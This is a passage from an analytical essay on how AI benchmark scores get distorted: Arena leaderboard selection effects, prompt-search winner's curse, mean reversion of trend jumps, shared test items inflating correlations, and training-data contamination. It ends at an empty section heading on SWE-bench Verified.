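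The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies got ratings of 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1097 and 1059. A simulation in the paper shows bigger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently. The gain is about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

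LMArena disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap and that the paper's simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. In LMArena's own simulation, based on real votes, the best of 50 identical versions gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes each. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the paper's simulation mixed luck with real differences between versions, and that helping developers find their best version is one purpose of a benchmark.

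The two sides' measurements are compatible. The best of 50 scores should exceed its true level by about 2.25 standard errors, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5 points after 3,000 votes. With that standard error, testing 27 versions would add about 10 points. The identical copies had intervals of roughly 20 points each way, which implies a standard error of about 10, so a 17-point difference between them is unremarkable. The excess also shrinks once users vote on the released model. If the final rating gives equal weight to 3,000 old votes and 3,000 new ones, about half of the excess remains. When a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena planned to label some scores provisional until they had 2,000 fresh votes.

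LMArena is right that luck explains only a small, temporary gain. But the programmer Simon Willison objected that its first reply ignored the main problem, that developers can publish only their highest-scoring version. If Arena voters really do prefer that version, new votes won't remove its advantage, though the advantage may not carry over to other tasks. So its rating can stay high while overstating general ability.

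Forecasters who use Arena ratings to measure ability, as Pimpale and colleagues did, need to consider whether the amount of private testing has changed. A constant amount would not affect the trend's slope, but if developers went from testing one version to testing 27, the trend would look too steep during the change.

### Choosing the best prompt

The same problem arises when someone tries many prompts or settings for one model and reports the best result. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call it the winner's curse and propose a correction named SIREN:

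1. Finish the search and fix a shortlist of prompts.
2. Take items that played no part in the search and split them randomly into two halves.
3. Use scores on one half to give each prompt a weight, with higher weights for better scores.
4. Average the prompts' scores on the other half using those weights.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten in the experiments, and average the results.

No item affects both the choice and the score within a split. The team tested the method with 11 open models on the mathematics and law parts of MMLU-Pro. It searched for prompts in two ways, at random and with DSPy, a program for optimising prompts. The table shows how far each reported score was from the team's reference value, in percentage points. For the middle column, the team picked a single winner on one half of the items, scored it on the other half, and averaged the results over ten splits.

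| Test and search method | Winner's score on all items | Winner's score on the other half | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

These results make SIREN look better than they should. The reference value is SIREN's own average over 100,000 splits of the same table of scores, so a close match mainly shows that ten splits are enough to estimate that average. SIREN's weights are also nearly equal in these experiments. For example, if one prompt scores 40% and another 30%, the first gets a weight of 52.5%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and part of the winner's apparent excess is a real advantage over weaker prompts, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

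The difference between the first two columns of numbers is a better estimate of the luck. It is 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four rows, which is probably slightly too high because choices based on half the items are somewhat worse. For someone who will use only the best prompt, its average score on held-out items matters more. A bias of under a point is small compared with a year of progress, but it can easily reverse the ranking of two similar models.

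### Do jumps above a trend last?

No published study appears to have tested whether models that score above the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's time horizon are followed by models closer to it. In a rough check of the index using Epoch AI's data from September 2026, three of the 13 reasoning models that set records scored more than 1 point above the fitted line, and each time the next record was closer to the line.

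| Record | Gap from the line | Next record | Gap from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | +1.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.4 |
| o3 | +1.4 | o3-pro | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | +1.6 | Claude Fable 5 | +0.5 |

Across all 13 models, the correlation between one record's gap from the line and the next record's gap is about zero, so knowing that a record is above the line barely helps a forecaster predict the next gap. The record returned to the line without falling, by rising more slowly than the line did. For example, o3-pro beat o3 by less than half a point while the line rose by 2.1 points.

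This is weak evidence of mean reversion. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction, and a line fitted to these models will always have some above it and some below. The gaps have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which is smaller than the standard error of about 1.8 implied by the 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro. Measurement error could therefore explain all of the gaps, although some of that error affects the whole scale rather than just one model.

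Fitting only record scores also hides some of the reversion, because the fit excludes any model that falls short of the previous record, however far below the line it is. After Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.1 and 161.6 in July. Both were about 2 points below the line, but the fit included neither. To judge whether a jump has lasted, a forecaster should look at all the leading models and treat a long wait for a new record as evidence too.

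Later estimates for the same models are mixed. Gemini 3 Pro led Claude Opus 4.5 by 3.1 points in the September data, but by only 1 point on Epoch AI's later page, *Claude Opus 4.5*. Claude Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro hardly changed, from 1 point in a June report by the news site ProPakistani to 0.8 points in September.

One large jump, the rise of almost 5 points that came with reasoning models, clearly lasted. Epoch AI notes that several changes came within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer. Later developers could use these methods too, whereas one model's luck with the test questions doesn't help the next model.

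Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174, which is 6 points above the line, is harder to judge. If its standard error is 2 points and models' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point around the line, the reversion formula gives an expected true score of about 169. This rises to about 171 if the standard deviation is 2 points, and about 173 if it is 4 points. The earlier gaps suggest a small standard deviation, but a 6-point gap would then be very unusual unless the line was wrong.

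Scores from later models can help distinguish between the possible explanations. The table shows the expected gap between the leading models and the old trend line, which rises by 14 points a year.

| Explanation of the 6-point gap | Six months later | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in measuring one model | 0 | 0 |
| A lasting jump, then progress at the old rate | 6 | 6 |
| A lasting jump, then 20 points a year | 9 | 12 |

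With a typical error of about 2 points per model, scores from one or two leading models after six months could be enough to tell luck from a lasting jump. Detecting the faster rate would take closer to a year, because it adds only 3 points in six months.

Time horizons leave the same ambiguity, which greatly affects long forecasts. The post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted several trends to METR's results. A straight line reached a horizon of one month in September 2028, while a quadratic curve, which lets progress speed up, reached it in November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years, the dates were July 2032 for the line and December 2029 for the curve.

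## What goes wrong when tests share questions?

When a model gets some questions right by luck, that raises its score on every test that includes them. The scores then agree partly because they include the same answers, and a forecaster can mistake that agreement for evidence about the model's ability.

### How tests come to share items

The simplest case is a test that is a named subset of another. MATH-500 has 500 problems from MATH, SWE-bench Verified has 500 of the 2,294 tasks in the original SWE-bench, and GPQA Diamond has 198 of the 448 questions in GPQA's main version. Scores for a subset and its parent often appear in the same table. For example, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table of published scores has separate columns for MATH and MATH-500, and for both versions of GPQA.

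The makers of a new test may also reuse part of an old one. To build *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) started with MMLU and dropped 5,886 questions that more than four of eight small models had answered correctly. They then removed faulty questions, added new ones from a science website and two other benchmarks, and raised the number of answer options from four to as many as ten. If they started with the 14,042 questions in MMLU's test set, at most about 8,200 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, or about two-thirds, can come from MMLU.

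Older collections of reasoning problems overlap in similar ways. *ThoughtSource* (2023) reports that every question in EntailmentBank also appears in WorldTree V2. SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, was created using questions from another set, ASDiv, as starting examples. ASDiv also overlaps with a third set, MAWPS, possibly because both contain questions from the same websites.

Composite indices can share whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses data from GPQA Diamond and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. The Open LLM Leaderboard averages six tests, including BBH and GPQA. A model that does unusually well on these two tests therefore rises in both indices.

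Few researchers have counted duplicate questions directly. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared questions across dozens of benchmarks and found 285 near-identical pairs in English, almost all identical word for word. Nearly all the pairs came from three combinations of benchmarks: about 100 between MMLU and SeaEval (which has questions about national cultures), about 100 between GSM8K and ToolQA (a test of using external tools), and about 80 between MATH and MMLU.

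The count covers only pairs from different benchmarks, and the collection leaves out MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. The collection lists 1,191 items for GPQA, probably because it combines several versions that contain the same questions. The real overlap among the tests that forecasters use is therefore larger than the 285 pairs counted.

### How much agreement luck alone produces

Suppose all the models in a group have the same ability, and each gets an item right or wrong by independent luck, with variance v per item. A score then has variance v/n on n items and v/N on N items.

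If the larger test contains the smaller one, each of the n shared answers adds v × (1/n) × (1/N) to the covariance of the two scores. The total is v/N. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

(v/N) / √((v/n) × (v/N)) = √(n/N)

With 100 items out of 400, the correlation between the subset score and the full test score is √0.25, or 0.5. The subset would appear to predict the full test moderately well, even though neither score contains any information about the models.

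Scores on two tests of N items each that share k items have a correlation of k/N, because their covariance is kv/N² and each has variance v/N, where v is the variance of a single item's score. If the tests have different lengths, N and M, the correlation is k/√(NM). The table gives this correlation for real tests, assuming that a model gives the same answer to a shared item both times.

| Tests | Items in each | Shared items | Correlation from luck alone |
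|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam and its text-only version | 2,500 and 2,158 | 2,158 | 0.93 |
| GPQA main and GPQA Diamond | 448 and 198 | 198 | 0.66 |
| MMLU and MMLU-Pro | 14,042 and 12,032 | at most 8,156 | at most 0.63 |
| SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified | 2,294 and 500 | 500 | 0.47 |
| MATH (test problems) and MATH-500 | 5,000 and 500 | 500 | 0.32 |
| GSM8K and ToolQA | 1,319 and 1,545 | about 100 | 0.07 |
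| MMLU and SeaEval | 14,042 and 275 | about 100 | 0.05 |

The figure for MMLU-Pro is probably well below its maximum, because the extra answer options change which questions a model guesses correctly. The last two rows show that a hundred duplicates hardly affect the total score of a long test. Duplicates matter more to someone who studies one topic, since about a third of the SeaEval questions in the collection are also in MMLU.

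Real models do differ in ability, which makes the effect of shared luck smaller. If their true scores have variance T, the correlation between the subset and the full test becomes

√((T + v/N) / (T + v/n))

The table compares this with the correlation between the same 100 items and the 300 items outside the subset. In both rows, the models average 70%.

| Standard deviation of true scores | 100 items and the full 400 | 100 items and the other 300 |
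|---|---|---|
| 4 points (similar models) | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 15 points (weak to strong models) | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Shared luck is therefore a serious problem when a researcher compares similar models, such as the leading models of one season, on short tests. When the models span several years of progress, their abilities differ so much that shared luck adds almost nothing to the correlation.

### Predicting only the remaining items

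A researcher who wants to know whether a subset predicts performance on other items should remove the subset from the target. With results for every item, that means scoring the models again on the N − n items left over. With only the two published scores, it takes a subtraction:

score on the rest = (N × full score − n × subset score) / (N − n)

If a model scores 60% on the 448 questions in GPQA's main version and 66% on the 198 of them that make up Diamond, it must have scored (448 × 60% − 198 × 66%)/250, or 55%, on the other 250. The calculation is valid only if both scores come from the same run. If different prompts had raised the main score by 2 points, the calculated score on the other 250 would be 3.6 points too high.

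Psychologists face the same problem when they correlate one exam question with the total mark. If a paper reports only the correlation r between subset and full test, a standard formula gives the correlation with the remaining items:

(r × s_N − s_n) / √(s_N² + s_n² − 2 × r × s_N × s_n)

Here s_N and s_n are the standard deviations of the number of right answers on the full test and on the subset. If scores are pure luck and the subset has 100 of the 400 items, r is 0.5 and s_N is twice s_n, so the result is zero, as it should be.

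Errors in level need a correction too. If the subset makes up a fraction f of the test, then

subset score − full score = (1 − f) × (subset score − score on the rest)

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used item response theory to select 30% to 70% of a benchmark's items, then compared models' scores on that subset with their scores on the full benchmark. On MMLU, one version of the method gave scores 8 points too high on average. If a subset contains half of the items, a score 8 points above the full score is 16 points above the score on the remaining items.

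Someone who only wants to know a model's full score should count the answers already in hand rather than remove them, since they are part of that score. Methods that estimate a full score from a tenth of the items are right to count them, and excluding them hardly changes the methods' accuracy. Bowyer and colleagues' lowest error of 1.9 points on the full test corresponds to 2.1 points on the items the model hadn't answered.

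### Backtests that contain part of the answer

Studies of smaller tests often report agreement with the full test as evidence that the smaller test is good. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept 35% of the items in 15 benchmarks, choosing items that separated models well and that larger models rarely failed when smaller ones succeeded. They then ranked 14 models on both the reduced and full tests. Agreement between the rankings averaged 0.93 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

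Even if the models' scores differed only by luck, a random 35% of the items would give a τ of about 0.40 with the full test, because the full test includes those items. The models' average full scores also ranged from 4% to 69%, so almost any third of the items should rank most of them correctly. When Qian and colleagues drew repeated samples of items and compared the samples' rankings with each other, τ averaged only 0.69. One likely reason is that two samples share fewer items with each other than a subset shares with the full test. The reduced tests are a reasonable way to save computation, but the τ of 0.93 overstates how well they would predict a ranking on new questions.

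Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried to avoid this problem when they prepared the data for BenchPress. They merged different versions of the same benchmark or model, which reduced the table from 316 to 304 benchmarks and from 188 to 181 models. They then removed rows and columns with too few scores. Without merging, BenchPress could have predicted one version's score almost directly from another's, and the finding that two factors explain most scores could have reflected repeated measurement instead of shared abilities.

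Some near-duplicates remain in the final table of 133 benchmarks. One is the text-only version of Humanity's Last Exam, which contains 86% of the full exam's questions. Even if a model scores 20 points higher on the text questions than on those with images, its text-only score is 2.7 points above its full score. Predicting the text-only score by copying the full score would then give a smaller error than BenchPress's median of 4.6 points. The table has only a few near-duplicates, so they can't have lowered the median by much.

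A backtest on benchmarks that share questions is especially misleading about how well a method will forecast future models' scores. Someone forecasting next year's record on SWE-bench doesn't have next year's score on SWE-bench Verified, so they lose the accuracy that came from the tasks the two benchmarks share.

Costa found that gains on MMLU and MMLU-Pro are almost equal in logits. Luck can't explain that result, because both tests are long and the gains were large. But MMLU-Pro kept many of MMLU's questions, so the result is weaker evidence that a forecaster could convert equally well between tests with entirely different questions.

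### Counting one test twice

An index can unintentionally give the same questions too much weight. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges this weakness in its method, which treats each benchmark's average score as one data point. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight in the fit without adding any new questions.

Suppose an index is a plain average of three tests, and scores rise by 20 points a year on test A and by 5 points a year on tests B and C. The index rises by 10 points a year. If the index instead counts the two halves of test A as separate tests, it rises by 12.5 points a year, and a forecaster who extends the line will predict 25% more progress.

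*Rosetta Stone* suggests fitting the index to individual questions, which would remove the problem of arbitrary splits. Where only overall scores are available, a cruder solution is to give a family of related tests, such as all versions of SWE-bench, the weight of one test.

Duplicates also make a score look more precise than it is. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous abilities, includes 200 questions about laboratory work and hazardous biology and chemistry. A comparison of their wording found 38 redundant questions, leaving 162 distinct ones. All 38 came from a single source, whose 66 questions formed only 28 groups when sorted by wording, the largest with 12 questions.

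The loss of precision can be worse than the count of 162 implies. If a model always gets every question in a group right or every one wrong, the average over all 200 questions is only as precise as an average over

200² / (sum of the squared group sizes) = 40,000/486 = 82

independent questions. The largest group alone contributes 144 to that sum. Scoring each group once would bring the number back up to 162. Similar wording doesn't guarantee the same result, so 82 is the worst case, but it shows that keeping duplicates in a test can be worse than deleting them.

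In a large test the same problem is often minor. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) found 821 groups of identical questions in TMMLU+, a Chinese-language knowledge test, but deleting the extra copies would shorten the test by only 4%. It also found a more troubling overlap: 136 of TMMLU+'s 20,160 test questions also appear among the questions set aside for training, tuning or worked examples. An evaluator who puts worked examples in the prompt could therefore show a model a test question along with its answer.

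### Confirmations that rest on the same data

Several analyses can agree because they used the same scores. For example, *Rosetta Stone*, Greg Burnham's analysis and BenchPress all found signs of "Claudiness". But the first two used essentially the same data, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled gaps in the BenchPress table from several leaderboards, including Epoch AI's. The agreement shows that the pattern doesn't depend on one statistical method, but it is much weaker evidence that the pattern would appear on new programming tests.

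Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon depended heavily on four RE-Bench tasks, so someone who cited it and the model's RE-Bench results as two separate signs of rapid progress would be counting those tasks twice. If a model has seen a shared test item in training, that also raises both scores.

Shared questions can also make a poor test look good. Qian and colleagues count agreement with other tests in the same field toward a benchmark's overall quality score. A new test could therefore score higher if it reused questions from existing ones, while a test of a neglected ability would score poorly. Among their 15 benchmarks, AIME 2024 had the lowest agreement with other tests in its field, with an average τ of 0.52. It has only 30 questions, so noise probably explains part of the disagreement.

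### High correlations without shared questions

Tests with no questions in common can still rank models in almost the same order, because a model that is good at one kind of task is usually good at others. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measured this with a number called effective dimensionality. They split the variation in scores into uncorrelated components with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and calculated

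(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The result is 1 if a single component accounts for all the variation, and 6 if six components contribute equally. It was 1.7 for the six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard, across 4,576 models.

Tests can produce a number this low without sharing any items. For six tests with equal variances and the same correlation r between every pair, the formula reduces to 6/(1 + 5r²), which gives 1.7 when r is 0.71. Correlations of that size are normal for a group that includes both weak and strong models.

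The two most similar tests were BBH and MMLU-Pro, with a rank correlation of 0.96. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* included BBH and the original MMLU in its search for duplicate questions, and nearly all the duplicates it found were between other pairs of tests. Shared questions therefore probably don't explain the correlation, although the search did not cover the questions that Wang and colleagues added to MMLU-Pro. An average that includes both tests still gives extra weight to whatever they have in common.

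When Sha and Zhao dropped MMLU-Pro, the effective dimensionality changed by less than 0.02, while dropping IFEval changed it by 0.30. Yet without MMLU-Pro, the leading model fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places, although nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten. In such a crowded ranking, small changes in the average score can move a model many places, so it is better to forecast the average than to forecast which model will lead.

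Sha and Zhao overstate their result when they call the remaining 4.3 of the six scores redundant. The model with the best average ranked only 441st on MATH, so a forecaster interested in mathematics would lose important information by relying on the average. Elsewhere, they describe effective dimensionality more cautiously, as a screening tool that depends on which models are in the data. When they sorted models by average score and looked at 500 at a time, effective dimensionality was 1.4 among fairly strong models but about 2.5 among the strongest. The tests therefore give more varied information about frontier models than the figure of 1.7 suggests.

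The choice of models can even reverse a correlation. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH and MuSR (a test of multi-step reasoning about stories) had a correlation of about 0.5. In a selection of 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation was −0.64. Both groups answered the same questions, so the difference must come from the models.

Model size is one reason scores rise together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found an average correlation of 0.64 between scores on the separate tasks within BBH. The average fell to 0.48 after controlling for model size. Size therefore explains some of the agreement, but even among models of similar size, those that do well on one task tend to do well on others.

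Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, compared two kinds of overlap, using 32 models and 89 benchmarks. To measure overlap in meaning, they drew equal-sized samples of questions from two benchmarks, turned each sample's text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated how similar the lists were. To measure overlap in performance, they correlated the models' rankings on the two benchmarks. The performance correlations were high for almost all pairs, while similarity in meaning stayed within a narrow middle range. Question format also affected the performance correlations, so two multiple-choice tests may rank models similarly partly because some models handle that format better.

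Neither measure can reliably detect shared questions. Performance may correlate highly because of ability, size or format, and a hundred identical questions among several thousand would barely change the overall meaning of a sample. Finding shared questions requires comparing the questions one by one.

The same ambiguity affects studies that predict one benchmark from others. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) took 12 benchmarks for AI that deals with the physical world and predicted models' scores on each from their scores on the other 11. It counted a benchmark as unique if the predictions for it were poor. Predictions could be good because the benchmarks share questions or because they test the same abilities. Deleting any shared questions and repeating the analysis would distinguish these explanations, because predictions based on ability should remain nearly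 as accurate.

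## How much does training on test material raise scores?

In controlled experiments, contamination (training on a test's questions or answers) has raised scores by between zero and more than 50 percentage points. The effect depends on how often the material appeared in training, how large the model was and what it was trained on afterwards. Outsiders can't inspect the training data of the commercial models that set most records, so they have to estimate the effect indirectly.

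### How test material gets into training data

Developers train models on text from the web, which includes most benchmarks. They usually try to filter out test questions, but they miss some copies. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports scores. The team has since fixed the error.

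Training data can include a benchmark's solutions without its questions. The tasks in SWE-bench come from real bugs in open-source Python projects, so the corrected code is public, along with release notes and discussions of the fix. A model trained on a recent version of Django, a popular tool for building websites, has been trained on the answers to many of the Django tasks.

Removing exact copies of test questions from training data still leaves reworded and translated questions, fragments of solutions, and synthetic data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) stresses that any of these can help a model reach the right answer. For example, a developer who asks a strong model to write practice problems may get back variants of test questions that the model has memorised. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that contamination can happen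 during pre-training, during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) or after release. After release, anyone who tests a commercial model online sends its developer the questions.

### Repetition, model size and forgetting

The cleanest way to measure the effect is to deliberately add test questions to the training data. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU. They varied how many times each group of questions appeared and left out 10,000 questions. The models in the table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount recommended by the Chinchilla scaling law.

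| Parameters | Questions left out | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Training on each question four times raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the two largest models' scores by about 16. This takes very little text, since one copy of 10,000 questions makes up about 0.003% of the 774-million-parameter model's training data.

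Training on more text weakens the effect. The smallest model scored 18 points higher on questions it had seen 12 times when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but showed no measurable advantage when it trained on 15 times the Chinchilla amount. Many current models are closer to the higher ratio. Llama 3 70B, for instance, reportedly trained on more than ten times the Chinchilla amount.

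The advantage disappears because models forget. In another run, Bordt and colleagues added all the questions early, then trained the model on five more Chinchilla amounts of new text. By the end, it had no advantage even on questions it had seen 144 times. When the team repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, the advantage shrank but never vanished.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, the direct contribution of an old update shrinks over T steps to

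(1 − γλ)^T

of its original size. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, only 5% is left after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot even faster than this. Bordt and colleagues calculate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data, and OLMo-7B the first 40%.

They also added four copies of each of four benchmarks to OLMo-7B's training data partway through its training. Its scores rose by an average of 17 points. The next 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain, leaving about 2 points.

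A later replication, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), also found forgetting, but it was less complete. Questions the model had seen 144 times still gave it a statistically significant advantage after five Chinchilla amounts of further training. So did the questions with the fewest repetitions, but not those in between. This pattern suggests the smaller effects were close to the limit of what the experiment could measure.

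These experiments are good evidence that a test question which appears a few times early in a long training run does little to inflate scores. The effect may be larger for famous tests, whose questions appear throughout the data, because Bordt and colleagues found that evenly spread repetitions left a stronger effect than repetitions near the end. Forgetting also gives little protection against contamination during post-training, because little training follows that stage.

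### When the model has to write out a solution

Multiple-choice questions are easy to contaminate because the model only needs to favour the right option. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied MATH, where a model has to write a whole solution. They trained models of up to 344 million parameters on data containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems. Scores barely changed with up to 10 copies, then jumped to near the maximum at around 100.

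These models were reciting solutions, and their scores fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers. Recitation also fails easily because one wrong token can throw off the rest. If a model gets each token right with a probability of 99%, it reproduces a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models with little contamination.

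These tiny models could solve almost no MATH problems unaided, so the study doesn't show what happens when a capable model has memorized part of a solution and works out the rest. That case is probably more common among current models.

### Contamination in fine-tuning

Late in training, much smaller amounts of test material are enough to raise scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary examples and the other on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six benchmarks, about 1,245 questions in all. The contaminated version averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for the clean one. It scored 40.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 21.7% for the clean version, but both scored 77.5% on another competition, AMC 2023. A third version, fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples,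 averaged 61.2%, so contamination produced part of the gain from more clean training with far fewer examples.

The same training on test material raises some models' scores much more than others'. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) used two contamination recipes, and the heavier one raised accuracy on GSM8K by 3.3 points for one model and 54.7 for another. No single correction factor can therefore recover the score a model would have had without contamination.

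Training on reworded test questions can raise scores as much as training on exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for "semantic duplicates", examples that are worded differently from a test item but teach a model how to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of Codeforces programming-contest problems. They searched all the post-training data but only 1% of the pre-training data, so the real figure for Codeforces is probably higher.

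However, some of this is arguably not contamination. One MBPP problem is to flatten a nested list, a common exercise for beginners. A model that has practised it has learned some programming, as a student would. Fine-tuning on duplicates of MBPP problems also raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55% to 67%.

The results for MuSR, the test of reasoning about stories, are more worrying. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions. Accuracy on that half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose as much on the other half. Accuracy on a second test, of detective puzzles, didn't improve. That comparison is weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the puzzles and might not have been capable enough to show any benefit.

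The team then tried a dose they considered realistic, with four duplicates of each chosen question among 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the questions without duplicates than models trained on clean data. But the team estimated the dose from MBPP, whose exercises are unusually common, and found no natural duplicates of MuSR. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model got worse during training. The experiment shows that a plausible amount of reworded material can raise scores, but the 10 points are not an estimate for a typical benchmark.

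### What each detection method misses

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for long sequences of text that also appear in the test, such as 13 words for GPT-3 or 50 characters for GPT-4. This finds copies but few rewordings. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied the GPT-4 method to the semantic duplicates they had found, it removed 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. Combining all the methods they tried removed 11% and 0.6%.

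Outsiders without the training data can instead compare a model's answers with the published solutions. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asks models to build whole programs that are already public, and measures the share of 12-token sequences in their code that match the original. For Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, the share was above 50% on 24 to 30 tasks. Eight other models did not reach 50% on any task. On a different set of coding tasks, *SWE Atlas* (2026) found little overlap between the reference solutions and the successful solutions of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. This method would miss cases where a model has memorized which function to change but writes the code differently.

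Another way to check for contamination is to ask a model for details of a test item that the prompt leaves out, but a good model can guess some of them. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the right file to fix up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% of the time on projects outside the benchmark. Failure to recall an item is also poor evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, since training on a solution can help a model even if it can't quote the solution.

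Researchers can also rewrite the test questions and see whether scores fall. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), the accuracy of six models on MMLU's law and ethics questions fell by an average of 20 points when the questions referred to their subject only indirectly. Some of that drop may be because indirect questions are harder.

Rewriting can also miss real contamination. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, created 2,048 new programming tasks in which the right answer depended on a private fact that no model could work out. Each task had four options, so an uninformed model scored about 25%. For each model and programming language, Singh trained two add-ons, each on the private facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared their results on the same tasks. Training on the facts raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points on the original tasks, 3.2 to 10.3 on reworded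 versions and 2.8 to 5.6 on restructured versions. A memorised fact therefore stayed useful when the question changed, unlike the memorised text in the MATH experiment. The sizes of these gains depend on choices such as how strongly Singh applied the add-ons, so they don't indicate how contaminated real models are.

Comparing scores on items from before and after a model's training cutoff avoids the need to rewrite items, but the newer ones may be harder. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 coding tasks created after the model's release. The model solved 17% of them, compared with 47% on SWE-bench Verified. Because the two sets of tasks come from different collections, it is unclear how much of the 30-point gap is due to contamination.

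### GSM1k and the strongest models of 2024

The most careful way to measure this effect is to write a new test that matches the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The new problems matched the originals in the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new test was no harder.

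The most affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on them at almost every size. The strongest models of the time, including the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could reason to some extent. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

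Memorisation explained only part of the pattern. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was just 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, yet it gave the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that synthetic data used in its training contained information about the correct reasoning steps. Llemma had almost no drop, even though its developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its training data.

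The result for the strongest models doesn't prove that their training data was clean. Suppose a model can solve a share p of the items unaided and has memorised the answers to a share c, regardless of difficulty. Its score is then

p + c(1 − p)

A model that has memorised 20% of the answers gains only 1 point if it could solve 95% of the items anyway, but 11 points if it could solve 45%. Zhang and colleagues favour a similar explanation, partly because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

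Sampling error also hides small effects. For a model that scores 90% on both tests, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 2.3 points. GSM1k therefore shows that contamination hardly distorted the strongest models' scores on easy arithmetic. This result may not hold for tests that are hard for the best models, where remembering an answer raises the score much more.

### The case of SWE-bench Verified

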